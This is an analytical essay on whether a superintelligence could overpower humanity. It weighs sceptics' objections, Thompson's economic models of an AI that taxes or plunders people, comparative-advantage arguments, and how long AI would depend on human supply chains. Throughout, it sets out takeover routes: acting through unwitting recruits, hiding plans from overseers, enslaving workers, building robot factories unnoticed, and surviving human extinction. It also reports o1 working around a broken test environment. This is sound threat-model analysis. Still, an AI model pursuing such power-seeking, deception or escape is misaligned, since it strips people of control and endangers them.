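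Some of Cegłowski's other arguments concern different premises. He says his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, mostly lay around playing World of Warcraft, so a brilliant AI might have no ambition either, which is a reason to doubt the agency premise. He jokes that such an AI might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies, but in doing so he concedes that it could get people to bring it things. He also argues that people who can't build a secure webcam can hardly expect to build a superintelligence with reliable values. If anything, this makes the danger worse, because a hostile system could take over insecure devices.

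Cegłowski also recommends looking at AI fears from the outside. If visitors in strange robes made an unanswerable case that a UFO was coming, a sensible person would still suspect a cult. This is fair advice for people who know they are easily persuaded, but it doesn't identify a false premise. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes his related complaint that AI risk is like string theory, interesting but "completely inaccessible to experiment". That was a reasonable description in 2016, but researchers can now test whether AI systems persuade people, though not whether a superintelligence would defeat them. (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023) reprints a passage in which Cegłowski says the pressing danger is people using machine learning to exploit other people, a view in which AI remains an instrument.

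Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech has since expressed a similar scepticism in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. In the subtitle, he calls AGI an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. Malone, who summarised the article for Neuroscience News, writes that AI cannot survive or act in the physical world on its own, and that specific rules for each field would protect people better than one giant AI law. Doctors, for example, would regulate medical AI.

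The objection depends mostly on the phrase "on its own". If a system can't survive without people, they have a way to stop it, which is a real difficulty for the strength premise. But the system could still act through others. Rules for separate fields might also fail to prevent a plan that crossed several of them, because the bank, the laboratory and the builders could each follow their own rules without anyone seeing what the whole project was for.

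### Where human power comes from

Grace gives a much fuller version of the factual objection in the counterarguments that AI Impacts published. She argues that individual intelligence is not why people dominate the planet. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, as well as furniture, electronics and information, though he invented none of these things. People share and accumulate small discoveries, so Bob benefits from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them.

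Bob also belongs to a society that coordinates far better. He has banks and instant messaging, whereas the most coordination Alice sees might be several tribes occasionally meeting to trade. Within Bob's society, individual intelligence seems to matter much less. Grace thinks today's geniuses live much like people of average intelligence.

If Grace is right, a system twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good, because one person adds almost nothing to the technology that everyone shares, and doubling that contribution would still add almost nothing. The system would only earn a larger share of what anyone can buy. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to produce an atomic bomb, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace argues that people who expect one somewhat superhuman system to invent better weapons than such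 a project are confusing what a person can do with what a society can do, an error she puts at a factor of about a hundred thousand.

That factor shrinks quickly if the system can be copied. Taking "several years" as three, the Manhattan Project used about 300,000 years of human work. Amodei's country of geniuses, with a million copies running at ten times human speed, would do ten million years of thinking in a year, so it would do 300,000 years' worth in about eleven days. But many of the project's workers were building and running plants, which thinking alone could not have done. Copying would therefore remove most of the shortage of thought, but the system would still need people for physical labour.

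An AI system doesn't share Alice's main disadvantage, which was being born too early, because it can read much of what people have written since her time. Grace accepts this. Her best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at coordinating and at extracting information from humanity's shared stock of knowledge, which might put them in an even better position than the usual argument assumes. She adds that some knowledge isn't on the internet. People pick up habits and skills from one another, and a factory owner benefits from ideas built into the machines that nobody may have written down. An AI system could get this knowledge by hiring the people who have it or by running the factory, if society let it.

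Much of Grace's argument therefore rests on social position. A person's power depends heavily on whether he has a job, whether anyone listens to him, and whether he is a citizen or the president. AI systems may have no property, vote or wages. Their owners would collect the money, so the systems would not grow richer by doing good work. A system that writes advertisements might slip in something that serves its own ends, but Grace presents this as a small exception. She also imagines AI systems that persuade people to hand them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority that suffers. In her story, the main obstacle is that everyone knows what they are after.

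Ownership and suspicion would hinder a system acting openly more than one working through others. But a system that relied on a recruit's bank account would need that person's continued help, so it could lose the social position it had borrowed.

### Whether intelligence beats other advantages

Grace doubts that intelligence generally matters more for power than money, allies and trust. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are somewhat more intelligent than the public, but not dramatically so, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, does not have major influence in the world.

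Defenders may answer that people are too similar in ability for such comparisons to be informative. Grace replies with chess ratings, which are based on game results. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart, while amateurs may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800 points above random play, so the human range is not obviously small. But chess players also differ greatly in how much they have practiced, so the ratings aren't a clean measure of intelligence.

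The evidence about earnings rules out the idea that power rises steeply with every increase in intelligence. It is much weaker evidence about a system far beyond the human range, because nobody can confidently extrapolate from an IQ of 130 to a superintelligence. The elephant example doesn't help much either, because elephants have never tried to control gnats. People do try to manage other species, and they largely control what happens to elephants.

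Grace reads the usual argument as assuming that a more intelligent party will end up with more control even if its rival starts with more of everything else. She knows of no reason to believe this. Defenders of the argument have at least a partial reason, because a more intelligent party can acquire money and allies. But it must acquire them before its rivals notice and respond with what they already have.

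Grace tests the argument for AI catastrophe against corporations, which pursue goals, do things far beyond any individual, seek power and don't fully share the public's values. The argument therefore seems to predict that corporations will take over the world, but people mostly keep them under some control, though they cause real problems. In a brief reply to her list, Nate Soares of MIRI said that people can't be combined into superintelligent corporations, and that if they could, he would want somebody to give those corporations the right values.

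Soares's reply is consistent with Bostrom's decision not to count companies as superintelligences. But a superintelligence that needed people to carry out its plans would share one weakness with a corporation, because its workers could resign, report it to the police or do the job badly. Until it could manage without them, Grace's comparison would apply to the work people did for it, though not to its thinking.

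### Room for improvement

A system can far surpass people at a task only if there is room to do the task much better than people do, which Grace calls headroom. Noughts and crosses has none, because a careful person already plays perfectly. Forks have very little. A brilliant designer might improve them faster than people do, but if forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, nobody will make one twice as good. Other tasks have little headroom because they are too hard for anyone. Grace doubts, for example, that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

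A superintelligence probably has much more room to outperform people at tasks they do with clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so one could have predicted that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. There is also room to outperform people at tasks that depend mainly on thinking time, because a faster mind finishes them sooner.

Contests are a special case, and they matter most for the strength premise. The best chess player gets no more out of a win than anyone else would, but may be able to win much more often. Persuading a minister against her staff's advice is also a contest, so a limit on what good advice can achieve does not limit how reliably one adviser can defeat another. Grace expects defences to improve too, so that much better advertisements soon meet much better resistance, and superb virtual prosecutors face superb virtual defence lawyers. This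 again depends on people having tools they can trust, because otherwise one side's improvement would go unanswered.

Soares answers the doubt about headroom by pointing to ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells that build proteins from genetic instructions. He thinks they show that only a lack of thought keeps people from having some superpowers. His idea seems to be that ribosomes prove matter can be arranged into tiny, precise factories, and that people lack similar machines because they don't know how to design them. This is good evidence that technology has a lot of headroom, but it doesn't establish that thinking alone would be enough to exploit it. Evolution produced ribosomes through an immense amount of trial and error, and a designer might need a good deal of laboratory work as well.

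### What thinking cannot speed up

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is close to one extreme on this question. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes him as saying that intelligence and energy have been the fundamental limits on human progress. He thinks that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could theoretically have anything else. But good governance is a large condition, because it requires people to agree.

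In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows the idea from economists, who study the marginal return to labour or land, meaning the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. In the passage that Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes, he points out that more pilots don't help much without more planes.

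*Machines of Loving Grace* names several things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. Experiments take time, data may be missing, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or be impossible to leave out, and physical laws set hard limits. An online simulator called *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lists these factors.

Drug development shows how waiting limits the gains from faster thinking. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with four years of analysis and design and six of trials. A system that thinks a hundred times as fast as people would finish the four years' work in about two weeks, but the drug would still take just over six years, so the whole project would go less than twice as fast. Thinking a million times as fast would save only another two weeks. A system that was also better at choosing experiments might need fewer trials or run them side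 by side, which could shorten the six years. But part of that time is spent observing what the drug does to patients over months, which better planning can't speed up.

Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit, because a tiny measurement error grows until it ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead takes measurements about a thousand times as precise, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Thinking harder about the old measurements can't supply that precision. As in a fusion reactor, though, quick corrections can sometimes replace a long forecast. An AI that wanted to influence a minister could adjust its approach after every conversation without predicting her decisions a year ahead.

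Sometimes no amount of reasoning can make up for missing data. A system can't deduce from public documents what a bank's directors said in private last night. It would have to wait, break into their messages or ask someone who was there.

Amodei finds it implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little, especially if it can make things happen as well as analyse, including by directing teams of people. His answer to the sceptics therefore depends partly on the claim that a superintelligence could act through people, since a system that can hire technicians gets more out of its intelligence than one that can only think. The limits on what thought alone can achieve also strengthen the premise that people would be useful to a superintelligence, because clinical trials need nurses and finding missing facts often requires someone to go and look.

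A Marginal Revolution post agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, arguing that human imperfections, institutions and laws constrain progress more than Amodei thinks. Such obstacles probably slow honest projects more reliably than dishonest ones, since a system willing to bribe an official would not always have to wait for a permit.

### How much superiority the objections can withstand

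Grace's argument works best against a system only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is the kind she says in a note that she has in mind. Against a single system of that kind, it defeats the strength premise. She points out one gap herself. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, then society as a whole can't solve a ten either. The first AI that can solve one has slightly surpassed both the best person and all of humanity at once. Finding an undiscovered flaw in widely used software might be a problem of this kind, and a single genius could then do a great deal of harm. But finding one flaw falls far short of what it would take to hold on to power afterwards.

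A system that surpasses people with their best tools has probably already overcome Alice's disadvantages, because it has the shared knowledge and its copies can work together. It could also handle the cat. The arguments from social position and delay still apply, since people would still own most things and experiments would still take months. Both give people time to respond, but people might not know they need to. The factual objection therefore weakens the strength premise here without defeating it. The circularity charge mostly fails, because being better at every individual dealing does not by definition mean getting control of the police.

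If surpassing civilisation as a whole includes having stronger armies and economies, the circularity charge is correct, because the conclusion is already in the definition. If it covers only thinking, the conclusion is a real prediction, and the emus and the drug trials are still reasons to doubt that victory would be quick. Grace thinks that AI systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could take over, at least in this century. For her the open question is how much of the world's thinking AI would do at first, and how much of that it would devote to gaining power. If that share began very small and grew over several decades, people would have long experience with power-seeking systems before they met one on that scale.

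## The case that it would trade with people or tax them

A superintelligence that nobody could stop might still leave people with much of what they produce, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) develops this idea in a series of models. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, grants most of what people who fear superintelligence assume. The superintelligence in his models gives human welfare no weight, tries to get as many resources as it can, and in most cases is too strong for any government to punish. He argues that these assumptions are not enough to conclude that catastrophe would follow.

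Thompson borrows Bostrom's example of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system needs zinc that people own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works out which it would choose in four situations, weakening people's position each time.

### Punishment and escape

In the first situation, governments can still fine the system, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. The system would gain most by stealing zinc unpunished, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. So it buys if it expects people to punish theft, which they will do only if punishment costs them less than the theft. Suppose the system could steal zinc worth $10 million. If recovering the zinc and punishing the system would cost $3 million, the threat is credible and the system pays the market price. If it would cost $30 million, people would let the theft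 go, and the system can steal safely.

Thompson says the same reasoning covers force, fraud and blackmail. But it fits fraud poorly, because people can punish only what they notice. If a bank and a planning office never find out what a factory is for, punishment won't deter the system that ordered it, however easy it is to impose. A system could also keep each theft too small to be worth pursuing. Thompson accepts this and compares it with the crime that societies tolerate because stopping all of it would cost too much.

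In the second situation, no government can punish the system, but several equally strong superintelligences control neighbouring areas and can't rob one another. If the local system takes everything, people permanently move their zinc production to a rival's area. The local system therefore has a reason to take little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

Competition between systems would protect people only if they could leave and a rival would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. But miners can move much more easily than a mine can, so a local system that mainly wanted the ore would lose little if they left. The rivals might also agree not to compete for people.

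### A ruler that expects to stay

In the third situation, people have nowhere to go. Thompson applies the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce, and gains more by taxing them every year than by plundering them once. The tax Thompson describes is still a kind of theft, since people get nothing in return, but it leaves them enough to make work worthwhile.

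The comparison uses four quantities:

- *S* is what the system gains by taking everything once.
- *T* is what it gains each year by taxing.
- *s* is what it gains each year after taking everything, when people produce less.
- *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to next year. If *d* is 0.8, then 100 tonnes of zinc next year are worth as much to it as 80 tonnes now.

The condition for taxing follows in a few steps:

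1. Taxing for ever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*).
2. Taking everything is worth *S* this year and *s* in every later year, which adds up to *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).
3. Taxing is at least as good if *T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*).
4. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*.
5. Rearranging gives *d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is the extra zinc the system could get this year by seizing everything. The left-hand side is larger if the system is patient and if production would collapse after the seizure.

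Suppose *S* is 100 tonnes, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The system then taxes people if 90*d* is at least 60, which means *d* must be at least 0.67. If *d* is 0.8, the system values taxing at 200 tonnes and taking everything at 140, so it taxes. If *s* were 35 instead, because machines could replace most of what people produced, the system would tax only if *d* were at least 0.92. With a *d* of 0.8, it would still value taxing at 200 tonnes but would value taking everything at 240, so it would take everything.

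If *s* rises to 40, the system would need a *d* of 1, and once *s* exceeds *T*, taxing is never the better choice, however patient the system is. Thompson assumes throughout that *T* is larger than *s*, so his conclusion depends on people producing more tax than the system could get each year by leaving them nothing.

### How patient a superintelligence would be

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because a digital system can have backups and no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. That is a reasonable guess about its preferences, but *d* also depends on its opportunities and its safety, so a system that could live for ever might still be impatient. If it could double its equipment every year, a tonne of zinc now would be worth two tonnes next year, and *d* would be at most 0.5. If it had a 40 per cent chance each year of losing its position to a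 rival, *d* would be at most 0.6. Either figure is too low for taxing to win, even when *s* is only 10.

The size of *S* matters too. People own mines, buildings and stockpiles as well as this year's zinc. If the system could seize all of these and they were worth 400 tonnes, it would need a *d* of at least 0.92 to prefer taxing, even with *s* back at 10.

In Thompson's model, *s* also stays the same from year to year. If machines kept improving, a patient system might tax people for a while and take everything later. How long it waited would depend on how soon machines could replace human labour.

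Thompson draws a warning for AI developers from this case. Some researchers have proposed building systems that care only about the near future, because these would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. He points out that a powerful system of this kind would be especially likely to plunder. Both claims could be true, since short-sightedness might make a system less likely to gain power but more dangerous if it did.

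He also thinks a patient system might limit its own power, as some rulers have done, by fixing a tax rate or capping its share. People who trusted the limit would invest more, so the system would have more to tax. But people couldn't enforce the limit on a system they couldn't stop, so they could rely on it only while keeping to it was in the system's interest.

### Payment in advance

In the fourth situation, the system has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many systems have weak claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People respond to the threat of theft by producing only what they need to live. The system can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, and the little they have mined isn't worth its effort. It must either ignore people or pay them now for zinc they will mine later.

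The system pays in advance if the zinc, after allowing for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as using its resources elsewhere. Suppose the trade would be worth 60 to the system with immediate delivery, and using its resources elsewhere would be worth 45. It pays if it values later delivery at 75 per cent or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise it ignores people, who go on living at subsistence level.

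Thompson's claim that people are worse off in each situation than in the one before hardly fits the fourth. People whom the system pays in advance receive the full benefit of the trade, whereas the taxpayers in the third receive nothing for their zinc. Those paid in advance do better because they can refuse to work.

A superintelligence might not accept that refusal. One argument in the LessWrong discussion *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* is that if people could make something valuable enough, a superintelligence could probably force them to make it. In his conclusion, Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the third situation. A patient owner would provide food, education and healthcare if these raised output, and would avoid torture that lowered it. But slave owners have often used violence to get more work out of people, so an interest in output doesn't rule out cruelty.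 People who can be forced to work also lose the bargaining power that got them paid in advance.

Thompson concludes that the very worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

- People cannot credibly punish the system.
- They have nowhere to escape to.
- The system cares too little about the future.

The figures above show that this list is incomplete. When *s* exceeds *T*, even a perfectly patient system takes everything, so a system that can replace people's output can ruin them without being short-sighted.

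Thompson thinks a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, but might harm people as a side effect of its projects. People could then pay it to do less harm, an idea he takes from the economist Ronald Coase's work on problems such as pollution. But it is hard to see what they would pay with, because the system would not need human labour and could take people's land or metal if it wanted them.

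### Agreements while power is shifting

People might make agreements with a superintelligence before it became that strong, while they still had some power. Goldstein explains in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* why such agreements could fail even when both sides would gain from them. He uses James Fearon's bargaining model, in which war destroys resources, so there is usually some way to divide them that both sides prefer to fighting.

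Suppose people and an AI are disputing resources worth 100. In a war, each side would have an even chance of winning them all but would use up 10 in fighting. Each expects 40 from a war, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. But suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent next year. It will then expect 80 from a war and accept nothing less in a settlement, which leaves people with at most 20. People who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an expected 40. The AI could promise not to demand more later, but people would have no way to enforce the promise.

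Goldstein also expects the two sides to misjudge their chances, because people find AI abilities hard to measure and the weapons would be new. He limits his analysis to systems with roughly human levels of power. He writes that the model doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as it doesn't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing in winning. His argument therefore concerns the period before people face a ruler like Thompson's. By his reasoning, that period could be dangerous even if both sides would be better off trading.

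### Comparative advantage

Thompson's system can tax people only if they produce something it values, although it would be better at producing everything. He uses comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo, to explain why it would leave any production to them. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at every task, because the better one has to give up something valuable to do the other's work.

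*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses energy to illustrate how both sides could gain from trade. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs only 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. If the person makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, she uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 she would need to make the hamburgers herself. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20. Both gain because the AI could make four hamburgers with the energy it needs for one video, while the person could make only one.

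Noah Smith applies the principle to jobs in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay that he reposted in 2026. He supposes that a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but using it as one would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering. So it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the person to see the patient.

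Smith argues that cheaper computing would not by itself end this trade, because a richer economy would find more valuable uses for AI, and using it on lesser tasks would then mean giving up more. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* contrasts people, whose main limit is time, with AI, whose main limit is computing power. Thompson's system might leave zinc mining to people to save its computing power for designing tiny machines or planning interstellar travel.

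Smith's argument is a good answer to the claim that people become useless as soon as a machine can do everything better. But he says only that people might keep well-paid jobs, and only if something limits AI without also limiting people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too.

### Wages below subsistence

Comparative advantage determines which party should do a task, but not whether the pay is enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the principle doesn't prevent hunger even today, when about 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished.

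Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how this could happen using a standard formula in which an economy's output is *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ, where *A* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from adding one more worker. AI that could do any job would act as a huge increase in labour. If the exponent *a* were 0.6 and everything else stayed the same, wages would fall to about 40 per cent of their former level if labour grew tenfold, and to about 16 per cent if it grew a hundredfold.

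Barnett acknowledges that AI could also help build factories and invent better technology, which might keep wages steady or raise them for many years. But he expects invention to slow eventually as it approaches physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed wages back up. If AI could replace any worker, wages could fall as low as the cost of running an AI, which might be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

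He thinks people could still avoid starvation by living on dividends, government payments or charity. Smith expects that governments would tax the owners of AI or restrict its energy use before letting people go hungry. These answers are sensible if people still own things and governments still have authority. But if nobody could stop a superintelligence, people could keep receiving dividends and governments could keep collecting taxes only if it allowed them to. Low wages would also undermine Thompson's argument, because a miner whose output is worth less than her food has nothing left over for the system to tax.

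People might also end up outside the AI economy without anyone robbing them. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model agents that can spend their money on one another's products or on producing for themselves. An agent that buys from others loses money over time unless enough of it comes back. Two agents trade in equilibrium only if each gets at least twice as much benefit per dollar from buying from the other as from producing for itself. With more agents, there are some equilibria in which weaker agents buy nothing from much stronger AI agents and so get no benefit from them. Cai and colleagues assume that each agent always divides its spending in the same proportions, which real buyers needn't do. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that trade would occur whenever an AI had something useful to sell.

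### The land and sunlight that people use

Even if a person's work were worth paying for, the resources she uses might be worth more to the AI. In the hamburger example, the AI saves 10 joules by trading with her. If it could instead take the 10,000 joules she spends on one video, it could make 500 videos.

In the 2024 MIRI essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues against enthusiasts for rapid AI development who say the Solar System is so large that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a shell that collects its light. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 0.00000005 per cent of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be about $77, and Yudkowsky remarks that Arnault won't give you $77 merely because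 he can afford it.

He compares people offering to pay for the sunlight with someone trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault would pay that much only if he wanted a biscuit and couldn't get one for less from anyone else.

Yudkowsky accepts comparative advantage and gives an example in which one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another. Trade cuts the more productive country's working time from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 hours to 45. But he says such examples assume that both parties and their labour continue to exist. Horses could still pull loads after cars arrived, but feeding them often cost more than their work was worth. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could be worth more to the settlers than the trade.

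Smith raises the same difficulty about horses, which he says lost out because people found more profitable uses for city land and for the effort spent looking after them. He thinks people could be in similar danger if AI's owners bid up the price of energy until others couldn't afford food. His 2026 introduction therefore calls for laws to ensure that data centres leave enough land and energy for people.

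With the whole Solar System to draw on, a superintelligence that cared even slightly about people could easily spare the energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But he argues that this abundance gives an indifferent superintelligence no reason to spare that energy, and he thinks nobody knows how to make one care.

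A superintelligence might instead be content with a small share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that a developer would count such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that companies profit from systems that keep working on hard problems. He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way to start a new copy and made it print the answer. This is good evidence that a model trained on hard problems can be persistent within a task, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want all the Sun's energy, since o1 was pursuing a goal its testers had set.

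Yudkowsky's essay is about a system that can already build a shell around the Sun. Such a system would hardly need human miners, and in Thompson's terms, its *s* would probably exceed its *T*. Yudkowsky and Thompson could both be right if a superintelligence taxed people while it needed their output and took their resources once it didn't. It might also act sooner to protect itself, because people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could challenge it.

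### Ants and horses

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) argues against the usual explanation, which is that people are so much stronger and cleverer than ants that they could take anything ants have. Ants could clean pipes, chase away pests, find leaks inside walls and mend cracks that people can't reach. People can't get most of these services by force, since killing the ants would yield only some soil and a few crumbs.

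She supposes a million ants would charge $5 a day, since they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. A colony that strips a 1.5-kilogram animal in three weeks moves about 70 grams a day. That is more than her estimate of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could clean it for about $5 a day, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell a colony what needs doing or offer it honey to leave the kitchen. An AI could communicate with people, and it could make a useful bargain without explaining its most advanced ideas. Even an unskilled person could be useful by moving out of the way when the AI asked.

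This convincingly answers the claim that a large difference in power makes trade pointless, but it doesn't establish that people would remain useful. Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things that people can't, whereas people might eventually have no ability that AI lacks. She thinks people might still have various niche uses for a while after AI became very powerful.

*Comparative advantage and AI*, on LessWrong, includes a similar dispute about mosquitoes. One side argues that the main barrier to trade is usually coordination, not power. The other replies that people might exterminate mosquitoes even if the two could trade, because killing them would take less time and effort than bargaining. A very fast system would also lose a lot of time waiting for people's answers.

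Horses are a better comparison than ants. For centuries, people fed and sheltered horses in return for their work, which was possible because people could communicate with horses well enough to direct them. But being able to communicate didn't protect most horses once engines could pull the loads instead.

### Whether taxed people are instruments

A miner who pays Thompson's tax is the superintelligence's instrument for part of her time, because that part of her work serves its goal. In the worked example, the system takes 40 of the 100 tonnes that people mine, so she works two days in five for its paperclips. Unlike the helper in Yudkowsky's laboratory story, she doesn't have to be deceived or given detailed instructions, and she can use the proceeds of the other three days for her own purposes.

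Citizens also work part of the week to pay their governments, but they usually receive roads, courts or schools in return, and in a democracy they can vote the government out. Thompson's taxpayers get nothing back and have no choice. An enslaved miner would be more fully an instrument, because the system could control all her working time. A miner whom the system paid in advance would be trading with it, as long as she could refuse and knew what she was agreeing to.

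Thompson therefore largely accepts that a superintelligence would use people, but he disputes how badly it would treat them. His reason for hope is the same usefulness that would lead the system to use them. If people and their equipment weren't useful to it, it wouldn't use them, but it would also have no economic reason to spare them. The miner is protected only while the system gets more zinc by leaving her a share than by running the mine without her.

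## How long a superintelligence would need human labour

A superintelligence could do without a miner once it had machines that could dig the ore. To do without people altogether, it would need machines that could also keep its hardware running. If such machines took fifty years to develop, two generations of people might work for it. If they took two years, it would use people only briefly, and if they existed before the superintelligence did, it might never need people.

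### What AI depends on today

AI systems run on chips in data centres. The chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so they need constant cooling as well as constant power. People run the power stations, mend the lines and service the pumps. Parts also wear out, and replacing even one of them draws on the work of people in many countries. Suppose a chip fails in a server:

1. Monitoring software notices the fault and stops sending work to the server. Nobody has to touch anything yet.
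2. A technician finds the server, slides it out of its rack and swaps the board that carries the chip. A driver has brought the new board from a warehouse.
3. At the factory that made the board, machines placed most of the components. Workers loaded the machines, inspected the results and repaired bad joints by hand.
4. At another plant, machines joined the chip to its memory and sealed them in a package. Technicians adjusted the machines and cleared the jams.
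5. The chip came from a factory where automatic carriers moved discs of silicon from machine to machine for weeks. Hardly anyone touched the silicon, but engineers and technicians kept the machines working.
6. Specialist firms built those machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns. Its staff assemble them from many suppliers' parts, then install and service them at the customer's factory.
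7. The silicon began as quartz and the wiring as copper ore. Miners operated and repaired the excavators, and furnace crews oversaw the refining.

People do little of the routine work in this chain. They mostly deliver things, set up machines and repair them when something unexpected happens. These jobs are harder to automate because they vary from day to day. The chain also branches into many other industries, since the driver's lorry needs tyres, the furnace needs electricity and the excavator has its own chips. A self-sufficient AI would have to automate repairs in those industries too.

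Some breaks in the supply chain would matter much sooner than others. AI Impacts puts the life of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, at about five to seven years, so a data centre could keep running for some time after losing its chip supplier. If its power supply failed, it would stop when its backup generators ran out of fuel.

### Whether an AI could survive killing everyone

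Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI that did this to a society like today's would probably doom itself too, because the grid would fail without its operators and nobody would make new chips. Each step in making an advanced chip depends on a few firms, often far apart. Much of what their engineers know is not written down, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

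A superintelligence might work out how to do all of this itself. But until it had tried, it couldn't be confident that it had missed nothing, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots as capable as human hands would greatly reduce that risk but not remove it, because capable hands aren't enough for jobs like repairing a chip-making machine, which very few people could do.

An AI would find it hard to practise these skills in secret. AI Impacts thinks that people could detect an AI running a chip factory or an electric grid far more easily than they could detect it lying about its goals. The AI could instead rely on skilled people, by persuading or enslaving them, until it had learned what they knew. AI Impacts expects this to be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate.

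That seems to overstate the difficulty. As Stock points out, people already build AI's equipment willingly, so the AI would have to persuade the engineers only if they found out what it was planning.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument also assumes the AI has long-term goals. An AI without them might not care about its own survival, though it would also have less reason to gather resources or kill anyone. Still, some people murder others and then kill themselves. The argument therefore gives an ambitious AI a reason to wait but doesn't guarantee safety. A commenter on the post agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but says the post overstates the AI's problems because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view.

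An AI could kill everyone without robots if it didn't mind being destroyed too. It could also rule without robots, through people who carried out its orders. Only an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would need robots, or something like them, that could do all the work people now do for it.

Many extinction stories, including Yudkowsky's story about the laboratories and the courier, supply this equipment through nanotechnology, meaning machines built on the scale of molecules. An AI could develop self-copying machines of this kind unseen and stop needing people almost at once. The danger doesn't depend on such machines being possible, because ordinary robots could do the same job more slowly. For example, an AI might gain control of one country by advising its leader, then have robots build more robots there until they could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people.

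The slower route would be much easier to see, and other countries might bomb the factories before the robots could work without people. But the AI might not need to hide the factories. A company that sold data centres with robot repair crews would find plenty of buyers, and people would gladly do whatever the robots couldn't yet do. AI Impacts is right that people would see the tests, but they might not recognise them as tests.

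### Rebuilding from scrap

The most extreme reply to AI Impacts is that an AI might need hardly any equipment to survive. Suppose that everyone has died, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel, and it controls two robots remotely. The robots search houses for more chips and panels, and each chip they find can run another copy of the AI. They also build new robots from salvaged parts. It might take them a very long time to make a new chip, but with no people left, they would be under no time pressure.

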